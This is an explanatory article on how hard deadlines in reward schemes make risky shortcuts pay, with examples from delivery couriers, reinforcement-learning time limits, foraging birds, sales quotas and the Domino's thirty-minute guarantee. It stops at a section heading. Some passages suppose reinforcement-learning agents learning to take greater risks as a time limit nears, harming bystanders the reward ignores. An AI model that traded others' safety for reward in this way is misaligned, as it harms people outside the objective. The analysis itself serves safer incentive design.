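# How Hard Deadlines in Objectives Push Agents Toward Dangerous Shortcuts

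## What a deadline in an objective is

An objective contains a deadline when the reward for a task depends on when it is finished. Food couriers in China, for example, can lose pay if an order is late. Waiting at a red light may make the order late, but riding through it risks a crash. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, describes this as a routine dilemma for riders until a recent change, which stops the delivery clock at some red lights. 傅 (2026), in *让骑手等得起红灯，这事为什么无比重要？*, quotes a rider, Liu Jian, on junctions where the red light lasts 180 seconds, which may be all the time a delivery has. At peak hours riders carry several orders at once, so one long red light can make more than one of them late.

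The courier is an agent, meaning anything that picks actions in pursuit of something. A reward is the payment or score the agent receives for what happens. The objective is the quantity the agent tries to maximize, usually the total reward it can expect. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes computer programs that learn by trial and error in the same terms. Such a program looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. Pay rules describe a person less exactly. *配送遇红灯计时即暂停，骑手“超时焦虑”迎来新解*, in the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily (工人日报, 2026), reports that Li Yufeng, a rider in Suzhou, said many riders do not want to run red lights and that seeing a colleague's crash affects them. A program has no such reluctance unless its designer or its training gives it something similar.

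### Hard deadlines, soft deadlines and slack

The words "hard" and "soft" come from real-time computing, the engineering of systems whose results must arrive at the right time. Bettati's *Real-Time Systems* calls a deadline hard if a late result may be of little use, disastrous or a fatal flaw, and soft if a late result keeps some of its value. Erickson and Anderson's *Soft Real-Time Scheduling* gives the example of a computer with a hard deadline for moving an aircraft's rudder, because moving it too late may cause a crash. A video decoder's deadlines are soft, because missing a frame causes only a visible skip.

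In an objective, the same words describe the payment. A hard deadline is a fixed time after which a finished task earns nothing, earns much less or brings a penalty. A soft deadline is a target time after which the cost of lateness grows gradually. If $t$ is the finishing time, $D$ the deadline and $V$ the reward for finishing on time, a hard deadline pays

$$R(t) = V \text{ if } t \le D, \qquad R(t) = V - L \text{ if } t > D,$$

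where $L$ is the loss for being late at all. A simple soft deadline pays

$$R(t) = V - c \cdot \max(0,\ t - D),$$

where $c$ is the charge for each minute of lateness. The hard version is a cutoff payoff, a payment that jumps at one exact time. One second late costs as much as an hour late. Erickson and Anderson survey other shapes as well, including rewards that fall off steeply but smoothly after the critical time, and one in which a job that finishes very early earns as little as a job that finishes very late.

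How much pressure a deadline creates depends on slack, which is the time left before the deadline minus the time the safe method is expected to take. If a courier has eight minutes left and the lawful ride takes six, the slack is two minutes. An unexpected three-minute red light reduces it to minus one, and riding through the light restores it to two. Real-time engineers call nearly the same quantity laxity, and a job whose laxity has reached zero must run at once or miss its deadline. For a system that controls a rudder, engineers secure enough time in advance. They assume the worst about how long each job will take and, as Erickson and Anderson note, usually install more computing capacity than the system needs on an ordinary day. A company can tie a courier's pay to a hard deadline without providing any slack, which leaves the courier to make up the time on the road.

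A dangerous shortcut is a way of saving time that raises the chance of harm to the agent or to others. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) contains a simple example, a traffic problem called Queue of Cars. The agent drives a vehicle behind a slow queue, nine slots from an exit. At each step it can stay in the queue, with a 50 percent chance of moving up one slot, or overtake, with an 80 percent chance of moving up and a 10 percent chance of hitting oncoming traffic, which ends the attempt. Staying in the queue takes 18 steps on average, so an agent with 25 steps left starts with a slack of seven steps. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and no other reward or penalty. A collision therefore matters to the objective only because it ends the agent's chance of reaching the exit, and harm to the people in the oncoming car isn't counted.

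One way to bring them in is to subtract a penalty for each collision. A large enough reward for speed can still outweigh the penalty. A safety constraint works differently: it is a limit on harm that must be met however much reward breaking it would bring. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the idea as separating "what we want" from "what must not happen", and that 2026 text adds that penalties in the reward rarely guarantee safety. The usual formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) sets out. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that

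$$\text{maximizes } J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le b_i \text{ for every } i,$$

where $J_R$ is the total reward to expect, each $J_{C_i}$ is the expected total of one kind of harm, and $b_i$ is the limit on it. In this form the limit caps harm on average, which is weaker than ruling out every accident.

### The ways time enters an objective

A deadline in an objective may not be obvious. The table lists seven arrangements that give an agent a reason to hurry, or appear to give one.

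| How time enters | What it does to the reward | Who pays for lateness | Who bears the harm of haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step cost | Subtracts a small penalty for each unit of time | The learning agent, in reward | In simulation, nobody; outside it, anyone near the agent |
| Discount factor | Multiplies the reward by a number below one for each step of delay | The learning agent, in reward | The same people |
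| Episode time limit | Ends the attempt at a fixed time | The learning agent, which forfeits any reward it has not yet earned | The same people |
| Late fee | Takes money from pay after a stated time | The worker | The worker and other road users |
| Customer guarantee | Gives the customer a refund or discount after a stated time | The company, unless it passes the cost to the worker | The worker and other road users |
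| Rating or ranking | Lowers a score that affects later work | The worker, later on | The worker and other road users |
| Deadline stated in an instruction | Nothing by itself | Nobody, or the person waiting if the need is real | Whoever depends on the work |

A step cost and a discount factor are both time-to-completion rewards, meaning that the reward is larger the sooner the task ends and doesn't jump at any fixed time. A designer who wants a robot to leave a maze quickly might subtract one point for every step it takes before it gets out. Discounting has a similar effect, but it multiplies the reward by a factor below 1 for each step. In Murphy's example the factor is 0.99, and a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. Discounting also shrinks penalties that arrive later. Murphy notes that with steps of a tenth of a second,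 a factor of 0.95 gives an agent a horizon of about two seconds. A penalty for a collision ten seconds away then counts for about 0.6 percent of its full size. A designer may choose the factor to make learning stable and unintentionally leave the agent almost indifferent to harm that is slow to appear.

Episode time limits come in two kinds that are easy to confuse. Trainers often stop an agent after a fixed number of steps just so they can restart it somewhere else and vary its experience. In other cases the limit is part of the task, as in a race. With this second kind, Pardo and colleagues argue, the agent must know how much time remains. They also point out that nothing after the limit counts toward the agent's objective, so it could learn to take greater risks as the limit approaches.

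For people, the arrangements differ mostly in who bears the penalty for lateness. 新华社's *从“红灯停表”看算法向善* (2026), another report from China's state news agency, describes penalties for lateness caused by waiting at red lights, a delay that riders could avoid only by breaking the law. A rating penalizes lateness more slowly. In the Workers' Daily report, Li Yufeng was concerned about the on-time rate, the share of orders that arrive in time. If a platform sorts its riders into pay tiers by that rate, the edge of each tier becomes another cutoff payoff. A delivery guarantee, such as pizza within thirty minutes, nominally charges the company, but how much of the charge reaches the driver depends on rules that the customer never sees.

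A deadline that someone merely states is an unusual case. A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing actions and using software tools. Its instructions may include a statement that ten minutes remain, even though nothing will happen when they run out. This is time pressure, a felt or stated shortage of time, with no payoff that depends on meeting the deadline. Any change in the agent's behavior must come from how the model learned in training to respond to such statements.

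The pedestrian in front of the scooter has no say in how heavily lateness is penalized under any of these arrangements. The courier also risks injury and lost work, and the restraint this encourages gives everyone else on the road some protection. A program in a machine has no body to protect, so its designer has to supply all of that restraint.

### Chosen risk and hurried error

A courier who runs a red light after checking the clock and judging the gap in the traffic has chosen a risk, because arriving on time seemed worth the danger. Another courier sets off on green, glances at the phone to see how many minutes are left and does not notice a person stepping off the curb. This courier did not weigh the risk. Haste narrowed their attention, and the resulting error caused the harm.

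Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), makes the same distinction. It defines an error as an action or decision that the person did not intend, and a violation as a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure. It counts shortcuts as violations but notes that they are rarely malicious, since people mostly want to get the job done. It lists time pressure among the conditions that make both errors and violations more likely. The driving questionnaire that *Driving behaviour in adults with attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder* describes also separates the two, classing jumping a red light as a violation and changing lanes without checking the mirrors as an error.

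According to *Human factors*, by Australia's offshore energy regulator NOPSEMA, people who weigh a shortcut often take it because putting productivity first will definitely achieve a target, while taking care means only "potentially avoiding an incident". A trained program can take the same shortcut without deliberating. If the shortcut scored better during training, training made the program more likely to take it.

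The errors people make when hurried have a rough counterpart in machines. Erickson and Anderson describe a design called imprecise computation, in which each job has a mandatory part that must finish before the deadline and an optional part that the system can cut off when time is short. The answer is then on time but less precise. The engineer decides in advance which work the system may drop, whereas a hurried person makes no such decision and may skip the safety check.

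The two routes call for different remedies. Chosen risk depends on the payoff, so a designer can remove the cutoff, lower the reward for speed, make detection more likely or impose a safety constraint. To reduce rule-breaking, Ireland's workplace regulator, the HSA, suggests removing reasons to cut corners, such as unrealistic targets. For slips, its *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances* recommends checklists, independent checks of critical tasks, fewer interruptions, better-designed controls and enough time. Punishment does little to prevent slips, since a fine cannot deter something that nobody decided to do, and NOPSEMA calls both retraining and discipline inappropriate responses to slips and lapses. More time appears to be the shared remedy, because a courier with a longer deadline gains less by running the red light and can focus more on the road.

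*Network models of driver behavior* points out that the study which made this division famous among traffic researchers only hypothesized that errors and violations have separate mental mechanisms, and that later authors cited the study as proof. The case for separate remedies holds without that proof, because changing an incentive can alter a choice only where a person or training process responds to it. Single events also often involve both an error and a violation. A courier may decide to run a red light and then, hurrying across, fail to see a truck.

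### Why people set deadlines at all

Deadlines let people work together when they cannot watch one another. A kitchen can time a dish and a customer can plan an evening around a stated hour. A delay in one job can also delay the next. Xinhua reports that some housing compounds kept scooters out, so a rider needed at least twenty minutes to walk in, hand over the order and walk back. For riders on schedules timed to the minute, a stop like that can disrupt several later orders. The video decoder faces the same constraint on a smaller scale. At 50 frames per second, it has 20 milliseconds to process each frame before the next is due.

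Deadlines also limit waste. An agent that isn't penalized for taking time has no reason to stop wandering, and a learning program can spend most of its training in places where it has nothing to learn. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason for a maximum episode length in some control tasks. Employers and customers want end dates for much the same reason.

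Some deadlines come from the world, and whoever sets the objective can't withdraw them. A surgeon with a bleeding patient is short of time whatever the terms of the hospital's contract on speed. Delay itself harms the patient, so a quick, rough procedure may be the safe one. The aircraft rudder is a similar case. Taking the time term out of such an objective would hide the danger of lateness from the agent without removing it.

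Most delivery deadlines are different. A meal cools little by little, with no sudden change at thirty minutes, so the customer's loss grows gradually, as it does under a soft deadline. The payer adds the sudden loss of pay at minute thirty.

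## Why a fixed cutoff can make risk pay: the theory

The sudden drop in reward at a hard deadline changes which way of working earns the most. The reason is mostly arithmetic, and the same arithmetic applies in route planning, the biology of hungry birds and the mathematics of gambling.

### The chance of finishing on time

Let $T$ be the finishing time, which the agent can't know exactly in advance, and let $P(T \le D)$ be the probability that the agent finishes by the deadline. As before, the agent gets $V$ for finishing on time and $V - L$ for finishing late. Its expected reward is

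$$E[R] = V \cdot P(T \le D) + (V - L)\,(1 - P(T \le D)) = V - L + L \cdot P(T \le D).$$

Since $V$ and $L$ are fixed, the agent can raise its expected reward only by raising the probability of finishing on time. Finishing early earns nothing extra.

Now suppose that a hurried method raises the on-time probability by $\Delta P$ but adds a probability $q$ of an accident. The accident does harm $H$, and the agent bears a share $s$ of it. Hurrying pays the agent when

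$$L \cdot \Delta P > s \cdot q \cdot H.$$

The other people on the road bear the rest of the harm, which doesn't appear in this comparison.

Suppose a driver has 6 minutes left before a deadline and loses $3 for arriving late. Careful driving takes 7 minutes on average and fast driving takes 5.5. Both times follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 minute, so about two-thirds of trips take within a minute of the average. The probability of arriving on time is 0.16 for a careful driver and 0.69 for a fast one. Driving fast therefore saves the driver about $1.60 on average (the 0.53 difference multiplied by $3).

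Suppose fast driving also adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a crash that does $50,000 of harm, of which the driver bears $5,000. The added risk costs the driver an average of $0.50 a trip and costs everyone together $5. Hurrying still leaves the driver $1.10 ahead, but everyone together loses at least $3.40. The total loss is larger if the $3 is a refund to the customer, because then the driver's gain from punctuality is partly the customer's loss. The driver is unlikely to learn quickly from experience, since even at twenty such trips a day, the extra crashes would be an average of 500 working days apart.

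The value of haste depends heavily on how much time is left, as the table shows for the same driver.

| Minutes left | Chance of arriving on time, careful | Chance of arriving on time, fast | Value of haste to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Below 0.001 | 0.006 | $0.02 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.31 | $0.86 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.69 | $1.60 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.93 | $1.30 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.99 | $0.46 |
| 12 | Above 0.999 | Above 0.999 | Less than $0.01 |

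Fast driving takes 1.5 minutes off the trip, so it changes the driver's pay only on trips that careful driving would have finished up to 1.5 minutes late. With 6 minutes left, more than half of careful trips would end in that range. With 12 minutes left, almost no careful trip would be late, and with 3 minutes left, almost every one would be late by much more than 1.5 minutes. Fast driving is worth more than the $0.50 it costs the driver only when about 4.6 to 7.9 minutes remain.

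A driver with these payoffs is therefore careful on most trips and reckless on the few that run close to the cutoff. If real drivers behave this way, a company's average crash rate could look ordinary even though most of the added danger comes from orders that are a minute or two behind.

### Why an agent that is behind wants variance

Fast driving shortens the average trip, but a gamble can raise the chance of arriving on time without doing so. Suppose the driver with 6 minutes left could take an alley that is sometimes clear and sometimes blocked. The average time is still 7 minutes, but the standard deviation rises from 1 minute to 3. The chance of arriving on time rises from 0.16 to 0.37, an increase worth about $0.63. With 12 minutes left, the alley lowers a near-certain arrival to a probability of 0.95. With only 3 minutes left, fast driving barely helps, but the alley still gives the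 driver a 0.09 chance of arriving on time.

Computer scientists have worked out the general case for route planning. Nikolova, Kelner and colleagues, in *Stochastic Shortest Paths Via Quasi-convex Maximization*, look for the route most likely to get a traveler to the airport before a flight. If a route's travel time is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $t$ is the time left, then

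$$P(T \le t) = \Phi\left(\frac{t - \mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. The best route is the one with the largest fraction. When the traveler has more time than the route usually takes, the numerator is positive and a larger $\sigma$ makes the fraction smaller. When the traveler has less time than that, the numerator is negative, and a larger $\sigma$ brings the fraction closer to zero, which raises the probability. If every route's average exceeds the time left, a traveler who must choose between equally fast routes should take the least predictable one.

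The least predictable route can be the best choice even if it is slower on average. *Optimal Route Planning under Uncertainty* (Nikolova, Brand and Karger, 2006) compares a route that averages 4 minutes, with a variance of 1, to one that averages 5 minutes, with a variance of 4. A traveler with less than 3 minutes left should take the slower, more erratic route. With 2 minutes left, it offers about a 7 percent chance of arriving on time, against 2 percent for the other. It is the better choice because the payoff drops abruptly at the deadline. When the penalty instead grows with the square of the gap between arrival and deadline, the same paper shows that the expected penalty is $(\mu - t)^2 + \sigma^2$, so variance always adds to it.

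Nikolova and colleagues also point out that a normal distribution is unrealistic for travel times because it gives some probability to negative times. They suggest the gamma distribution, which has no negative values. With gamma distributions of the same means and standard deviations, taking the alley in the invented example raises the on-time probability from 0.16 to about 0.42, so the result doesn't depend on using a normal distribution.

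Engineers sometimes deliberately make on-time probability the objective. *Maximizing the Probability of Arriving on Time* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2017) applies Q-learning to it, in which a program learns the value of each action by trial and error. This may be harmless when choosing between ordinary roads. These routing papers deal only with arrival times, and a less predictable route need not be more dangerous. A railway crossing that may be closed adds variance without much danger to a driver who obeys the signals, whereas overtaking into oncoming traffic adds danger along with the chance of arriving sooner. The formula treats these two risks alike unless someone adds the harm to the objective.

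### Hungry birds and desperate gamblers

Small birds in winter face a deadline at dusk. They can't feed at night, so they must store enough energy during the day to survive until morning. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, set out the model of this problem that the biologist David Stephens published in 1981. A bird starts with energy reserves $x_0$, has time $s$ left to feed and needs reserves above $x_s$ by nightfall. It chooses between two sources of food that provide the same average gain $g$ per unit of time but differ in variance. The bird has the better chance of surviving if it chooses

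$$\text{the variable source when } x_0 + gs < x_s, \qquad \text{the steady source when } x_0 + gs > x_s.$$

Biologists call this the energy budget rule. Suppose a bird has time to visit only one of two food sources. One always provides one unit of food, and the other provides two units or none with equal probability. If the bird needs two units to survive, it will certainly die if it chooses the fixed source, but has a 50% chance of surviving if it gambles on the other. If it needs only one unit, the fixed source guarantees survival, and gambling lowers its chance to 50%.

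Some animals seem to behave this way. In *Foraging Theory*, Stephens (1990) describes experiments by Thomas Caraco and colleagues on yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds. The birds preferred a fixed reward when they got enough food to maintain their weight and a variable one when they didn't. Stephens took this as a hint that they were minimizing the chance of getting too little food rather than maximizing their average intake.

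Later results were mixed. Houston and Rosenström cite a 2013 review in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch when experimenters changed the animals' energy budgets. They also note that monkeys and people often leave the variable option after a loss, which the rule never predicts. The review allows that some predictions may have been wrong because experimenters misjudged the conditions the animals had evolved to expect. Still, the mathematics establishes which choice gives the best chance of survival, while the experiments only partly support the idea that animals make it. Similarly, knowing what a courier's pay scheme rewards isn't enough to know what couriers will do.

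Houston and Rosenström also explain how the effect of a cutoff changes as it approaches. The value of energy to the bird jumps at the survival threshold only at dusk. Earlier in the day, a bird slightly below the threshold can still catch up, so an extra seed makes a modest difference on either side of the threshold. Similarly, a courier with forty minutes left may have other chances to make up the time, and the pressure to gamble becomes acute only as those chances run out.

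Stephens's model counts starvation as the only way to die, but the review points out that a bird may also meet a predator while it feeds, a complication that matters even more for road safety. If both food sources are equally dangerous, the bird's best choice in this kind of model stays the same. If the variable source is more dangerous, the bird has to weigh the extra chance of getting enough food against the extra chance of being eaten. For a courier, the equivalent danger is a crash, which may also kill someone else.

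More than one threshold can make a moderate gamble the best choice. Houston and Rosenström describe an experiment in which rufous hummingbirds preferred an option with intermediate variance. One explanation is that an animal needs a certain amount of energy to survive and a larger amount to reproduce, so a moderate gamble may sometimes let it reach the higher threshold without the risk of falling below the lower one. Delivery platforms that sort riders into pay tiers could create the same pattern. A rider slightly below one tier's cutoff and safely above another's might move up by taking a small risk, but a large risk could drop them below the lower cutoff.

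The original gambling version of the problem has a target but no time limit. In their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*, the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage considered a gambler who has to reach a fixed sum at a casino whose odds favor the house. The best strategy is bold play, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target with a win if that is less. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* writes this bet as $\min(f, 1 - f)$, where $f$ is the gambler's current fortune and the target is 1.

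Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gambler has $10,000, needs $20,000 and wins each even-money bet with probability 0.45. One bet of $10,000 gives a 45 percent chance of success. Betting $1,000 at a time until the money doubles or runs out gives about 12 percent. Each bet loses money on average, and those losses tend to add up over a long series of small bets, so the gambler's best hope is to get lucky on one large bet. The gambler understands the odds and accepts them because ending with $19,000 is no better than ending with nothing.

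Bold play often remains optimal when playing time is limited. *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems* (2016) proves this for games in which the chance of winning is at most one half and a win pays no more than the stake. According to *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, if bet size is capped, bold play within the cap is still optimal when the cap is an exact fraction of the target, such as a half or a third, but a different strategy is better under some other caps. Even with a cap, the gambler must accept unfavorable bets to have any chance of reaching the target.

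Drivers who take risks because they are late have less reason to stop than gamblers do, because gamblers bear their own losses, while some of the risk the drivers take falls on other people.

### Paying for speed draws attention away from care

A reward for speed can reduce care even without a cutoff. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) studies jobs in which an employer can measure some parts of the work but not others. One of its examples is home remodeling. Delays are common and can badly disrupt the owner's life, yet contracts seldom include a reward for finishing on time. Contracts for commercial buildings often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, whereas a homeowner can't easily measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice.

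Their model has a contractor who divides attention between timely completion, $a_s$, and the qualities that nobody can measure, $a_c$. The homeowner pays

$$S = \alpha x + \beta,$$

where $x$ is measured punctuality, $\alpha$ is the extra pay for each unit of it and $\beta$ is a fixed wage. The contractor's effort has a personal cost that depends only on the total, $a_s + a_c$. Up to some level, the contractor is content to work without any incentive. The homeowner values both kinds of attention, and if $a_c$ is zero, the job is worth nothing.

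If $\alpha$ is zero, the contractor does as much work as they would willingly do and has no reason not to divide it as the homeowner wants. If $\alpha$ is positive, moving attention from quality to speed earns more money and takes no extra effort. The contractor therefore moves all of it, and the homeowner gets a worthless job on time. If $\alpha$ is negative, the contractor neglects punctuality. The best contract of this form therefore pays a fixed wage with no reward for speed. This is true even if the contractor doesn't mind an uncertain income, so the result doesn't depend on a need to protect the contractor from risk.

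Delivery companies record riders' speed to the second, but they usually have a record of a rider's care only when it lapses and something goes wrong. A rider who checks junctions properly and one who barely looks will deliver most of their orders in the same condition. If only speed affects pay, riders shift their attention from the road to the time, which can lead to hurried errors as well as deliberate risks.

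The result that speed should earn nothing depends on two strong assumptions, that attention to one task comes entirely at the expense of the other and that a job done with no attention to the unmeasured task is worthless. In a more general version of the model, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best reward for the measured task is lower when the tasks compete for effort and higher when doing one makes the other easier. Both cases occur in delivery. A well-packed bag and a familiar route help a rider to be quick and careful, but crossing a junction faster leaves less time to look. The scarcity of clauses about timely completion in remodeling contracts fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention another plausible explanation, which is that owners often change the design during the work, and this would void such a clause.

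A steady reward for speed encourages agents to take less care on every trip. With a cutoff, that incentive is concentrated on trips running close to the deadline, and agents that are already behind also come to prefer options with more variable outcomes.

### What cutoffs do to salespeople

Some of the best evidence on how people respond to pay cutoffs comes from sales departments, because companies keep exact records of what each person sold and when. Many salespeople have a quota to reach by the end of a quarter or year. Kwak (2014), who worked in the business software industry, describes the usual arrangement in *The Cost of Comp Plans*. A salesperson earns a low percentage on sales up to the quota and higher percentages on sales beyond it, and the count restarts each period. Four deals in one quarter can therefore pay much better than one deal in each of four quarters, and a deal signed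 a day after the quarter ends may earn a lower rate than it would have the day before.

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied such a scheme at a leading software vendor. The data covered close to 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average price of around $350,000 (Kwak). For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned if it had closed a quarter earlier or later. He then estimated the extra discount the salesperson gave to close it in the quarter that paid a higher commission. Salespeople accepted significantly lower prices when the timing raised their commissions, and the mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 percent of its revenue.

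The discount endangers nobody, but it works much like a dangerous shortcut because it lets the salesperson meet the cutoff while somebody else bears most of the cost. Larkin ruled out the possibility that the vendor was simply charging different customers different prices. A reader of Kwak's article who reported 25 years in the industry objected that managers usually have to approve discounts of this size, and that managers push to close deals by the end of the quarter to meet their own targets. If so, part of the effect comes from managers responding to their own cutoffs.

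The pattern extends beyond a single company. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found that manufacturers' sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year and lower at the beginning than in the middle, separate from ordinary seasonal variation. It is hard to tell from company-level figures whether employees shifted sales from one year to another or worked harder as the year ended. This matters because extra effort is what the company wanted to buy.

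Steenburgh, a marketing researcher, found that bonuses mainly made salespeople work harder. In *Kinks as Goals*, Kuhn and Yu studied small retail sales teams whose pay included both a lump-sum bonus and points at which the commission rate rose. Teams sold more on average on days when a bonus or a higher rate was within reach, and unusually many finished the day right at the bonus. Teams also stopped where the commission rate rose, even though each further sale would have earned them more. Standard economic models predict the opposite. People seem to be able to treat a threshold as a goal in itself, which would give a target influence beyond the money attached to it.

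Kwak suggests that companies may keep these schemes because the extra effort is worth more than the lost revenue, and because experienced salespeople would probably suspect that any new plan was an attempt to cut their pay. He also cites Larkin's suggestion that accelerating commissions attract overconfident salespeople, who then work harder than their real prospects justify. The sales studies support only the conclusion that people notice cutoffs, change their timing and effort to meet them, and sometimes give away their employer's money to do so. None of these studies measured physical danger, and a salesperson who would readily discount a software license to meet a cutoff might refuse to take a physical risk.

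### Where the argument fails

The driver in the invented example hurries because other people bear nine-tenths of the harm. A driver who bore all of it would face a $5 cost for a $1.60 benefit and would drive carefully. Bearing about $16,000 of the $50,000 would be enough to remove any gain from hurrying. But this works only while the penalty for lateness is modest. If the penalty were $10, hurrying would be worth about $5.33, and even a driver who bore the full harm would hurry. That would be better for everyone together if lateness really does $10 of damage, as it might with urgent medicine, but it may be good only for the driver if a company chose the figure to advertise its speed.

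Ownership can make agents bear some of the harm they cause. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that strong incentives for output suit independent contractors who own their equipment, because they lose money if they neglect it. A courier who owns a scooter has this reason to look after it, but owning the scooter gives the courier no comparable reason to look after a pedestrian, and a legal claim for the pedestrian's injuries may exceed everything the courier owns.

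The argument also fails when there is ample slack, but how much is enough depends on how predictable the safe method is. Suppose careful driving takes 7 minutes on average and the deadline is 10 minutes away. A careful driver is late about once in 740 trips if the standard deviation is 1 minute, but about once in six if it is 3 minutes, which leaves many trips on which rushing could help. A company that plans around the average trip may therefore give its drivers too little time when something goes wrong.

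Finally, a cutoff can encourage a dangerous shortcut only if one is available. A driverless train on a closed track runs at a speed fixed by equipment it can't override, so a penalty for lateness would not change how it runs. Few jobs are so tightly controlled. A courier whose scooter can't exceed the speed limit can still run red lights, and one who stops at every light can still look at a phone while riding.

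## The thirty-minute pizza guarantee in company and court records

From 1984 to 1993, the American chain Domino's Pizza promised customers that their order would arrive within thirty minutes or they would pay less for it. Crashes involving Domino's drivers led to scores of lawsuits. The fullest account of how the guarantee worked comes from one of these, *Wauchop v. Domino's Pizza, Inc.* (1993), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana. Susan Wauchop died after a driver for a Domino's store hit her minivan, and her family sued. Judge Miller wrote opinions in February and April 1993, each on a request to throw out part of the case before trial. At that stage a judge has to read the evidence as favorably to the plaintiffs as it reasonably allows, so the opinions describe what the plaintiffs' evidence could support before any jury had decided whether to believe it.

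### The terms of the offer

Tom Monaghan, who founded Domino's in 1960, at first only recommended that stores discount or give away late pizzas, according to *The failure of the Domino's 30-minute delivery guarantee*, a later history in The Hustle. Newspapers covering the end of the guarantee dated its start to 1984. The Deseret News reported that late pizzas were free from 1984 until 1986 and $3 off after that. The change reduced what a late pizza cost the store but kept the thirty-minute cutoff.

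Many Domino's stores were franchises, run by independent owners under the company's name and rules. These franchisees, not Domino's Pizza, Inc., paid the $3 refund for a late delivery. The profit on a pizza was roughly $0.80 to $2.00, so a refund on a single-pizza order turned that profit into a loss of $1.00 to $2.20. Because the refund applied once per order, it took a smaller share of the profit on larger orders. A divisional vice president of finance at Domino's testified that he favored ending the guarantee at company-owned stores because it was bad for business.

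Domino's planned to meet the deadline with fast kitchens and short trips. It expected a store to make a pizza in about ten minutes, which left twenty for everything else. Its standard franchise agreement, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana quoted in February, also limited where a store could deliver. A driver had to be able to reach every address within thirty minutes of the order in "the least favorable driving conditions", while obeying every traffic law and taking due care. On paper, then, a driver always had enough time to drive lawfully. Engineers also plan for the worst conditions when a deadline is hard.

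The company's own figures suggest that many drivers had little time to spare. The Hustle reports that in 1985 Domino's claimed an average of 28 minutes from phone call to doorstep, only two minutes inside the deadline. It also claimed to have met the deadline 89 percent of the time in 1984 and 95 percent in the late 1980s. These numbers fit together only if delivery times hardly varied. If the times followed a bell curve around 28 minutes, an 89 percent success rate would require a standard deviation of about 1.6 minutes, which is implausibly small for trips through traffic to different addresses. The figures may have been imprecise, as publicity figures often are. Or a great many pizzas may have arrived just before the cutoff, which a payment that drops at minute thirty would encourage.

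The share of late orders may also have been higher than Domino's claimed. The chain paid $78 million in refunds for late orders in the year before the guarantee ended, according to The Hustle. At $3 each, that is 26 million late orders. If those were only 5 percent of all orders, each of its roughly 5,200 stores was filling about 270 orders a day, which seems high for a small delivery shop.

Domino's also had a rule, called rack time, that automatically marked a pizza late if it was still in the store twenty-five minutes after the order. The company argued that this took pressure off drivers, since nobody had to race with a pizza that already counted as late. Judge Miller replied that one could also infer the opposite, because a pizza still on the rack at twenty-four minutes had to reach the customer within six or the franchisee would lose money. In the earlier invented example, six minutes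 was also the point at which the driver gained most from rushing. The rule relieved drivers only on trips with less than five minutes left, and an earlier limit would have removed more of the pressure.

### How the pressure reached drivers

The Deseret News reported that Domino's never charged its drivers for late pizzas. But Jack Simpson, who had delivered for the chain on and off for four years, told the paper he tended to rush a little more when a pizza looked likely to be late. The franchisee's $3 loss therefore seems to have influenced at least some drivers, even though they paid none of it.

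The guarantee probably put pressure on drivers partly through their managers. Domino's hired mystery customers who ordered pizzas every month, timed the deliveries and reported back. According to The Hustle, Monaghan said the company used these tests to help decide employees' pay, bonuses and promotions. A manager whose bonus depended partly on the tests had a reason to want fast drivers, however the drivers themselves were paid.

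Some stores embarrassed drivers who delivered late. At one outside Indianapolis, employees kept a tally of late deliveries, and each week the driver with the most had to wear a badge that read "King of Lates". Jesse Colson, a teenager who delivered for the store, never had to wear it. He died in June 1989 when he hit a utility pole while speeding to a delivery on a rainy Saturday night. He wasn't wearing a seatbelt, and his girlfriend, who also worked there, told a newspaper that he may have left it off to save a few seconds at the customer's house.

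Franchisees disagreed about how the deadline affected their drivers. Jeff Farmer, who owned two stores in Washington State, told reporters that nine out of ten 18-year-olds would drive five miles an hour faster if given a time limit. Levin (1993), writing in Virginia's Roanoke Times, said headquarters had reportedly told Farmer to follow the marketing rules or close. Domino's had been more flexible with a franchise in Spokane, Washington. About a year earlier, it had let that franchise keep the thirty-minute promise but stop paying the refund, according to the Ann Arbor News' *30-Minute Guarantee Under Fire*. Drivers there still had a deadline, but the store no longer lost $3 when a pizza was late. The franchise made the change to save money. Four consumer groups then cited it as the safer policy, although their spokesman, Keith Mestrich, said he had no statistics on accidents related to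 the guarantee.

Domino's also penalized bad driving. David Flores, a Domino's driver in California, said the company fired drivers for a single moving violation on the job and that this kept things from getting too hectic at his store, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury Award Ends Domino’s 30-Minute Delivery Pledge*. Tom Wallace, whose family business ran 12 stores around Roanoke, described a milder rule. He said Domino's checked driving records every four months and anyone with four speeding tickets in three years lost the job. Either rule punishes a driver for a shortcut only if a police officer sees it. Police in Roanoke County stopped a pizza driver every week or two, usually for driving 10 to 15 miles an hour over the limit. Lieutenant S. B. Turner told Levin that there was "no pattern, no problem". A driver could probably speed on many trips before getting four tickets.

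### What Domino's counted

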